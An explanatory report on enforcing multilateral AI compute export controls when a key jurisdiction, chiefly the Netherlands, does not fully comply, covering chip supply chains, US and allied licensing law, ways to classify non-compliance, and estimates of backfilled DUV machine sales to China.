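# Enforcing multilateral compute export controls when a major jurisdiction does not comply

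## Compute export controls and the countries that must apply them

Compute export controls are legal restrictions on supplying other countries with the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or with the means of producing it. The United States began the current set in October 2022, with China as the main target. The controls cover specialised AI chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, the rental of chips that stay in data centres abroad. No single country supplies all of these, so the controls depend on a handful of other governments, above all those of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A hold-out is a jurisdiction whose cooperation matters but which refuses the shared controls, adopts weaker ones or fails to enforce them. The Netherlands is the current example. In November 2026, the Dutch government formally rejected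 the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press it to match US limits on chipmaking machines (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

### Who makes AI chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute for short. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways in which compute is different. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. Officials can measure a chip's performance and write a numerical threshold into a rule. Finally, very few firms supply the best chips. Export policy relies mostly on this last property, but the firms are spread over several countries, which gives rise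 to the problem of countries that do not comply.

The American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips and have other companies manufacture them. The usual unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

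A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold data and feed it quickly to the die. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, and also does the packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory is a tighter chokepoint for AI than logic because phones and laptops also use advanced logic. In 2025 the four American designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese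 customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls stopped nearly all such sales.

Chip factories, or fabs, depend on specialized toolmakers. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Nikon of Japan sell the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

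Older DUV lithography machines can still make advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers turned to them after the Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. By exposing each wafer several times, they have produced chips such as Huawei's Ascend AI chips, though at higher cost and with more defects. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese fabs.

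### Chips, machines and remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports for the US Commerce Department, restricts finished chips whose "total processing performance" (TPP) is above a set threshold. This gives chipmakers a reason to redesign their chips to avoid the restrictions. After BIS restricted the H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made a version for China with slower links between chips, the H800, and sold it lawfully until BIS rewrote the threshold a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

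Chipmaking equipment is a separate target of export controls, since a country that can make its own chips has less need to buy them. These controls cover the sale of new machines and the servicing of installed ones, which need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that US toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may.

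Remote access means using chips located in another country, usually by renting capacity in a data centre. For years this seemed lawful, because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations when the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Southeast Asia. Under the rule of November 2026, suppliers and data centre operators need a licence once a data centre anywhere gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a tiny share of the millions of chips in the world. The rule may not stand. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026),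 doubts that existing law gives BIS all the powers it now asserts, and points out that BIS had backed a bill to grant them, which Congress has not passed.

Which countries are likely to hold out depends on what is being controlled. For chipmaking machines, they are the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms could backfill, meaning they could lawfully sell what complying countries withhold. For finished chips, they are trading hubs where diversion happens, meaning someone moves the chips to a prohibited user or country after an apparently lawful sale. For remote access, they are the countries that host the data centres.

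### How a licence works

Export controls usually require exporters to get permission first, and are rarely outright bans. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts American controls by what triggers this requirement. The trigger can be an item on the Commerce Control List, a customer on BIS's Entity List, an intended use such as making advanced chips in China, or a service such as an American engineer's work in a Chinese fab.

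The exporter then applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies under a published policy. The agencies refuse applications under a presumption of denial unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason, and weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review. CSIS describes the presumption of denial on chips for China as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban.

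Until January 2026, applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, to China faced a presumption of denial. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that total H200 shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users have received. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The chips must also enter the United States first and bear a 25 per cent tariff there, as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result,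 because firms seldom apply under a presumption of denial.

The presumption of denial still applies if the same H200 goes to China from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. Two governments can also list the same machine with very different results. Japan, for example, introduced its equipment controls in 2023 without a presumption of denial.

### How US law follows goods abroad

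Export law normally stops at the exporting country's border. The United States has two ways of extending it.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US export law, wherever it is, if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value. The general threshold is 25 per cent. It drops to 10 per cent for a few heavily embargoed countries, and for certain sensitive items any amount of controlled content is enough. Under the general threshold, a Dutch machine with controlled American content worth a fifth of its price would not be covered.

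The foreign direct product rule applies US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that rely on American equipment, when they are bound for specified destinations or customers. The rule can apply even if the finished product has no American content. For example, the German company Bosch sold about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024 without a US licence. Bosch disclosed the sales itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

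BIS has widened the rule repeatedly. In 2020 it applied the rule to chips made for Huawei. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment containing any amount of American-origin chips, and it counts chips made on American machines as American. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth.

No allied country has a real equivalent, and without one, a control can be ineffective. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms lawfully moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Allies can generally add items to their own national control lists. The Netherlands used an EU provision on public security to control chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Japan used a trade law from 1949. So when an ally's controls are weaker than the American ones,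 missing legal powers are only part of the reason.

### Unilateral, plurilateral and multilateral controls

A control is unilateral when one state imposes it alone, and plurilateral when a few states align their rules, often informally. Multilateral controls come from standing regimes with a wide membership. The regime most relevant to compute is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civil and military uses.

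Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of items that need a licence. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. The arrangement has no penalty for a member that approves every application or carries out no inspections. Members usually have one chance a year to add an item to the lists, and the process can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document rules out measures against any particular state, so it is poorly suited to controls aimed at China. Russia is a member and can block any addition, and the arrangement has been largely deadlocked since 2022.

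The American chip controls therefore developed outside it. They began unilaterally and became plurilateral in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own equipment exports under a reported deal with Washington whose terms the three governments never published. The chip controls are a multilateral control regime only in the looser sense of an arrangement in which several states agree what to control while each licenses exports under its own law.

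### US controls since October 2022

The main American steps, from BIS's announcements and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and American support for advanced Chinese fabs. |
| October 2023 | BIS catches the chips that Nvidia had adapted for China, and extends licensing to more countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. |
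| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, widens the foreign direct product rule and adds 140 companies to the Entity List. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce it. |
| August 2025 | Washington lets Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip, to China for 15 per cent of the proceeds. BIS ends licence-free supply of equipment to foreign-owned fabs in China. |
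| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

Until January 2025, almost every change tightened the controls. Since then, Washington has loosened some and tightened others, which complicates its requests to allies. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), political scientist Sojun Park argues that disputes inside the administration over chip sales to China have made outsiders doubt its commitment to the policy.

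### Two purposes

The official purpose of the controls is to slow a rival's military use of AI. BIS describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Researchers have also proposed using the controls as leverage for AI safety rules. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments that control the supply of chips could see who is building powerful systems, steer chips towards safer uses and cut off reckless developers. Several proposed agreements between states to limit dangerous AI development would depend on that leverage.

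A hold-out harms these purposes in different ways. When the purpose is to slow a rival such as China, the harm depends on how much controlled hardware reaches it. If the Netherlands keeps allowing sales of DUV machines, China gets more chips sooner, but it still lacks EUV machines, and the remaining controls still delay it. A friendly country that ignores the rules only to equip its own laboratories does little damage.

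A safety rule has to bind every developer capable of building a dangerous system, so that same friendly country could be the whole problem. One unsupervised project there could defeat the rule, even if the country exports nothing to China and the project uses too few chips to change the balance between great powers. A government is also unlikely to accept inspections in return for chips if a hold-out sells it the same chips with no conditions. Licensed sales to a rival, however, can help a safety rule. Allowing H200s into China gives a rival more compute, but a licence that requires the buyer to screen its users gives regulators some view of who is using the chips, which they would not have with smuggled ones.

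## Telling refusal, partial adoption and lax enforcement apart

A government needs to know what a hold-out is doing before choosing a response. Diplomatic pressure may persuade a minister who has declined to write a rule, but it will not give an understaffed customs office more inspectors, and more inspectors cannot stop lawful sales. Non-compliance with compute controls takes five forms, and one country can show several at once.

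| Form | Observable signs | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Ministers reject the control in public, and national law contains no licence requirement for the item | A national order that already covers the item on some other legal basis |
| Narrower rules | Firms lawfully supply goods, services or customers that partner countries restrict | A line-by-line comparison of the rules that finds no gap |
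| Equal rules, lenient licensing | The lists match, but large licensed shipments continue | Licence decisions with many refusals, or conditions that keep volumes small |
| Equal rules, weak policing | Controlled goods reach prohibited users without a licence, and journalists or foreign agencies find them first | Regular inspections, prosecutions, and penalties larger than the profit on the sale |
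| Withdrawal after joining | A repeal, an expiry or an announcement that officials will not enforce the rule | The same items on another list or in a replacement rule |

Trade figures don't show whether a jurisdiction has refused the controls, adopted them only in part or enforced them laxly. A lithography machine arriving in Shanghai looks the same in customs data whether its exporter needed no licence, held one or evaded the requirement. An assessment has to start with the jurisdiction's rules, because a licensing decision means little until one knows which items need a licence.

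The Dutch government, for example, rejects the MATCH Act but has adopted part of the American package of controls. Since September 2023 a ministerial order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), has required licences for chipmaking equipment that the EU's common list leaves out, and ministers have amended it at least three times. Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, described the remaining gaps to the Senate in February 2023, in testimony that Allen and Goldston (2025) reproduce in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, their study for CSIS. He said the Dutch and Japanese controls would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, would not single out companies as the Entity List does, and would contain nothing specific to Chinese firms that build chipmaking equipment. Sales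 through these gaps are lawful, so they reflect narrower rules rather than lax enforcement.

Servicing is harder to classify. The 2023 order covers "specially designed" components and accessories as well as whole machines, so Dutch officials can already require a licence for some spare parts. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China, but ChinaTalk later described ASML as still free to service advanced fabs. If ASML needs licences for the parts and gets them, the problem is lenient licensing, which officials could end without changing any rule. If an engineer's visit needs no licence, the government would have to write a new rule to restrict it. Only the licence decisions would show which is the case.

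A control's wording is weak evidence of how officials apply it. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), ministers promised to assess each application on its merits and said the measure was "not an export ban". They also called the policy country-neutral, with officials weighing the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. Under the same published text, officials could refuse exports to nearly every advanced Chinese fab or approve nearly all of them.

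What looks like lax enforcement can also be the result of a narrow rule. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found components made by TSMC in a Huawei AI chip, and reporters traced a route through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered from TSMC. The apparent breach was of American rules, and Allen and Goldston describe Taiwan's China-specific restrictions as covering twelve categories of chipmaking equipment. On that description, the case fits a narrow Taiwanese rule better than lax enforcement by Taiwan.

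A repeal is likewise only a first sign of withdrawal. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) amended the Dutch chipmaking order and revoked a separate order on additional dual-use controls. An analyst would have to check whether the items the revoked order covered had moved to the EU's own list before calling the repeal a retreat.

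### Inability and unwillingness

A government may fall short because it cannot do more or because it does not want to. Allen and Goldston divide the requirements for effective controls into authority (the legal tools), capacity (the money, staff and systems to run them) and will. They compare American powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and find the allies' powers narrower almost everywhere. EU members, for instance, have no export control list of companies, so to restrict exports to a named firm they must use sanctions, which need unanimity among member governments. But every ally in the study can still add chips and equipment to a national control list, so narrower powers explain only part of a shortfall, and the rest must come from a lack of capacity or will.

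Officials' statements about their legal powers are weak evidence of what the law allows. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they had used existing laws to impose restrictions that they had previously thought would need new laws.

*New Momentum, Old Problems*, which Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter wrote for CSIS in spring 2026 as Congress took up the MATCH Act, contradicts the earlier CSIS study. Benson and Linafelter write that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot unilaterally control items outside the Wassenaar lists, and that joining a small group to control DUV equipment would take long legislative work in both countries.

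The laws do not support this claim. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state ban or require a licence for items missing from the common list for reasons of public security, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. A Dutch decree lets the responsible minister create a national list by ministerial order, according to a Dutch government letter to parliament. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant (2024) names Article 4 of that decree as the basis for the chipmaking order. That order applies only to equipment missing from the common list, so it could not exist if Benson and Linafelter were right. In Japan, Article 48 of the 1949 trade law allows controls on exports that would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". The Japanese government cited it in 2023 when it restricted 23 types of equipment.

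Their claim holds in a weaker form. Dutch and Japanese export control powers cover goods, software and technology, so neither country has an obvious way to blacklist a Chinese company. The Dutch government must also give a public-security reason for its controls. In 2023 it argued that uncontrolled exports had implications for "public security interests, including international peace and stability" (translated in Mondaq's *The Netherlands publishes new export control rules for production equipment for semiconductors*). Allen and Goldston argue that European governments could restrict engineers' services by reading their existing controls on help with weapons of mass destruction as broadly as Washington did in 2022. That would stretch the law much further than adding a machine to a list, though less than blacklisting a company. The Dutch government therefore faces no legal obstacle if Washington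 asks it to require licences for more DUV machines, but it does if asked to copy the Entity List.

South Korea offers a rare comparison of a government's conduct before and after it gained the legal power to adopt controls. Until August 2024 its Foreign Trade Act tied controls to the lists of the established multilateral regimes, so the government could plausibly say it lacked the power to join the American, Dutch and Japanese controls. Parliament then amended the act to allow for "equivalent" multilateral cooperation. By March 2025 South Korea had still added no such chip controls. Seven months is a short time to draft rules, but a lack of legal power no longer explained the absence of controls. Allen and Goldston point to the country's dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation.

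Capacity is easier to measure. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office the following year. Even so, the head of BIS told Congress in March 2024 that its data tools were inadequate and that staff relied on systems from 2006 and 2008. If the best-funded agency struggles, weak enforcement by a smaller one is not good evidence of bad faith. A practical test is to offer the government shipping data, training or joint inspections. If it accepts and then brings cases, it lacked capacity, but if it keeps declining, it probably lacks the will.

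Unwillingness has several causes. ASML earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China, according to the 2026 CSIS article. China has also shown that it will retaliate. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, Beijing's response disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's plants in Mexico. Former US officials say some allied governments do not see the security case for the controls, and Washington may not always have presented it to them in detail. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals.

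### Management or punishment

International relations scholars have long disagreed about why states fall short of their commitments. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states keep most of their agreements and that deliberate cheating is unusual. They attribute most lapses to ambiguous wording, governments' limited control over their own officials and firms, and the time large changes take. They consider sanctions costly and seldom effective, and recommend open reporting, technical help and talks about what the rule requires.

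George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argue that a high rate of compliance proves little if states sign only agreements that require what they would have done anyway. They define an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from the policies they would otherwise have followed. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by breaking it while others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it. The fact that states comply with shallow agreements without penalties is therefore no reason to expect them to do the same with deep ones.

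Wassenaar fits the enforcement school's argument well, since members can comply easily when each keeps full discretion over its licences. The chip controls are more demanding. To comply, the Dutch government has to give up a large part of its most valuable company's sales, and the enforcement school would expect it not to comply fully unless it faced a penalty or received compensation. But the management school has a point about the 2023 deal. Because the terms are unpublished, outsiders cannot show that the Netherlands has broken any promise, and a penalty for breaking secret terms would be hard to defend. Penalties or payments make most sense where a government has the power to act but profits from not using it, while clearer terms and practical help suit cases of weak enforcement.

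### The same tests applied to the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200 sales to China to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement. The change therefore makes licensing more lenient without withdrawing the control.

Outsiders could not judge how lenient BIS's licensing was until November 2026, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control statute to publish the licensing data in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted,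 while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The committee emphasised that some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its chips, but the Pentagon formally added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after their approvals.

Anyone judging American licensing by shipments in July would have called it strict. That month Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). One reason was that the Chinese government was itself restricting some purchases, which Nvidia disclosed in a filing described in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter ending in October,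 and has since stopped all such shipments.

The administration presents the sales as good for the country. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". President Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some officials argue that a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. The Commerce Department also says applicants must meet significant extra security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

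Critics doubt that those requirements are strict in practice. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. New York Times reporters visited the listed address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Nvidia's general counsel testified that he had shown BIS's draft conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, who suggested edits, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary published by House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that it is unclear whether BIS adopted any of the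 edits. The empty building is the most worrying of these reports, because a licensing office should at least check that a buyer exists.

Washington also takes a share of the proceeds, so it earns money when it approves licences, which makes its security argument less convincing abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that it collects this share through the 25 per cent import tariff, perhaps because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of course have left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. These changes also strengthen the Dutch complaint of double standards.

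One remedy for lenient licensing is to reduce the licensing agency's discretion. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, much as it can with arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

US treatment of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is harder to classify. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is located. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new section of the regulations, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS did not clarify this until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements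 for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the requirement still applied, but that bona fide data centre operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), read this as clearing up an ambiguity. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called it an admission of failure in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), and argued that American firms may have sold an untold number of chips through the gap. Nobody has a reliable count. The figure in circulation, hundreds of thousands of servers, is a guess that one anonymous source gave the South China Morning Post and that Tom's Hardware repeated in *US closes loophole*.

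A general collapse of policing is implausible. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to China, and Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for 2026. More likely, BIS's own rule changes left exporters, and perhaps its own staff, unsure of the law, which is the kind of failure that Chayes and Chayes describe. If the requirement was in force throughout, as BIS maintains, the agency should be able to bring cases over unlicensed sales between May 2025 and May 2026. If it brings none, the year will look more like a temporary withdrawal.

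## Estimating the loss when a supplier country keeps selling

When a country keeps selling lawfully, its sales weaken the regime only to the extent that the buyer could not have obtained the same goods elsewhere. The size of this loss depends first on what the country makes.

A sole supplier can defeat an export control on its own. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so if the Dutch government let it sell them to China, every other country's restrictions on those machines would achieve nothing.

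A maker of substitutes can replace part of the lost supply. The *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025 names Nikon and Canon as the company's main rivals in DUV machines. If the Netherlands stopped all DUV sales to China but Japan did not, Chinese fabs could buy immersion machines from Nikon, up to the number Nikon could build.

Selling parts undermines a control more slowly than selling complete machines. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and ASML warns that it could hardly stay in business without them. If Germany stayed outside a lithography control and let Zeiss supply Chinese toolmakers, those toolmakers would still have to build the rest of the machine, so the sales would restore little capacity at first. But ASML could not drop Zeiss, and the other members would have to tolerate these sales for years.

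### A formula for backfilling

A simple formula helps to organise the estimate. It is an illustration, not an established method:

share restored = min(withheld demand, hold-out capacity) × relative quality ÷ withheld demand

Withheld demand is the number of machines the buyer would have bought from the complying countries. Hold-out capacity is the number that the hold-out's firms can supply to that buyer, and "min" takes the smaller of the two. Relative quality is the useful output of one substitute machine divided by that of one withheld machine.

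Suppose the complying countries withhold 100 machines, and the hold-out can supply 60 that are each 0.7 times as productive as a withheld machine. The buyer gets the equivalent of 60 × 0.7 = 42 machines, so the hold-out restores 42 per cent of what the control withheld, and the control still denies the other 58 per cent.

The result is only as accurate as the two estimates behind it. If the hold-out could supply 120 machines, the buyer would take 100 and recover 70 per cent. If it could supply only 60 machines as good as the originals, the buyer would recover 60 per cent.

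Relative quality also depends on what the buyer wants to make. An older DUV machine may be as good as a newer one for car chips, much worse for AI chips, and useless for chips that only EUV can print. An analyst should therefore estimate the loss separately for each kind of chip. The formula leaves out price, though a hold-out's firms can charge more once their competitors have gone. It also covers only lawful sales, so smuggled chips need a different method.

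### Stockpiling before the rules take effect

Governments usually discuss a control for months before it applies, and buyers use the time to stock up. In the example above, suppose the buyer gets 30 of its 100 machines before the control applies. The hold-out supplies 60 of the remaining 70, equivalent to 42, so the buyer ends up with the equivalent of 72 machines. The control now denies the buyer 28 per cent of the machines it wanted, less than half the original figure, although the hold-out has sold no more than before.

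Chips are easier to stockpile than lithography machines. Allen and Goldston note that DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model released in May 2024 on Nvidia A100 chips bought before the American controls of October 2022. That stockpile was still useful 19 months after the rules took effect. But stockpiled chips lose value as better ones appear, whereas a lithography machine can print new chips as long as someone maintains it.

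China had time to stock up on chipmaking machines because the allies imposed controls at different times. ASML's sales there surged between the American controls of October 2022 and the Dutch order of September 2023. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to a timeline published with Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

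The surge continued after the Dutch order took effect because some existing licences still allowed deliveries. TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024) reports that the government did not revoke licences for two advanced models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, until 1 January 2024. According to TrendForce, China's share of ASML's machine sales was still 39 per cent in the last quarter of 2023. Applied to the sales in ASML's *Summary US GAAP Consolidated Statements of Operations*, that share comes to about €2.2 billion in three months, roughly what ASML sold to China in all of 2022.

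ASML had another explanation for the surge; by its account, much of it was a backlog of Chinese orders. In a passage quoted by TechPowerUp, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, wrote that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because world demand exceeded supply. He said ASML filled those orders when other customers postponed deliveries in 2023.

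The backlog and stockpiling explanations are compatible. According to TrendForce, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed the strong sales of 2023 to orders received at the end of 2022. Those orders came just after the American controls, when Chinese buyers had good reason to fear that Dutch controls would follow. Orders from 2021 would point to a backlog and orders from November 2022 to stockpiling, but ASML's published sales figures don't separate them.

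### China's share of ASML's sales

Figures for China's share of ASML's business often disagree because some count only machines and others include servicing and upgrades. Caixin reports that China made up 33 per cent of "total sales" in 2025, but TrendForce takes the same figure from ASML's earnings presentation, where it is a share of system sales. ASML's annual report puts China at 29.1 per cent of total net sales. The 27 per cent in Benson and Linafelter's CSIS article matches neither measure.

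| Year | China's share of ASML's system sales | China's share of all ASML sales | All ASML sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14–15% | – | – |
| 2023 | 29% | 26.3% | €7.2 billion |
| 2024 | about 40% | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% | – | – |

The system shares for 2022 and 2023 come from TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, and the 2024 share comes from a December 2026 Hindustan Times article. The shares of all sales are ASML's own figures, and the last column multiplies them by the company's total net sales.

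Mixing the two measures produces false trends. Caixin's timeline lists 29 per cent for 2023, 36 for 2024 and 33 for 2025, but two of these figures are system shares and one is a share of all sales. The fall in 2025 therefore appears to be three percentage points, when it is about seven by either measure.

The amounts are more informative than the shares. In January 2024 ASML expected export restrictions to cut its China sales by 10 to 15 per cent that year, but those sales rose by about 41 per cent. The restrictions may still have prevented the sales ASML expected to lose, since they applied only to certain models and customers. Chinese fabs could keep buying older immersion machines. Heise online's *Lithography systems* lists one of these, the NXT:1980Di, among the machines ASML may still sell to China, although some advanced fabs could not get licences for it. If stockpiling before the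 Dutch rules had been the main cause of the 2023 surge, sales should have dropped once the rules applied. Instead they rose, which suggests either strong ordinary demand or more stockpiling ahead of further controls.

The fall in 2026 is also smaller than it looks, because most of the drop in China's share comes from faster growth elsewhere. China supplied 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months, according to the Hindustan Times, and 23 per cent of its equipment sales in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. But ASML expects its total revenue to grow by about 36 per cent in 2026, to between €44 billion and €45 billion. If China's share of all sales is 20 per cent for the year, ASML will sell it about €9 billion worth of goods and services, only some 5 to 7 per cent less than in 2025.

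### What the machines add to China's chip output

In October, IO+ published an estimate of more than 300 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, which may already be low. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both estimates probably cover only immersion machines. ASML sold 653 DUV machines of all kinds worldwide in 2024 and 2025, and China was its largest market in both years, so the total number of DUV machines in China should be much higher.

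If the higher estimate is right, at least half of the fleet arrived after the Dutch controls took effect. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. So the sales that the Dutch rules still allow have added more machines than China had accumulated by the end of 2023, including those it bought in that year's rush. If the Netherlands had stopped all sales at the start of 2024, and Nikon had not supplied machines instead, China would have about half the immersion machines it has today.

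ASML's production capacity has not limited these sales. China has added roughly 60 machines a year since the end of 2023, while ASML sold 45 immersion machines worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Capacity could become a limit in 2027 and 2028, when ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can build. A machine sold to China would then be unavailable to a customer in Taiwan or South Korea, so China might get fewer machines even without a new rule.

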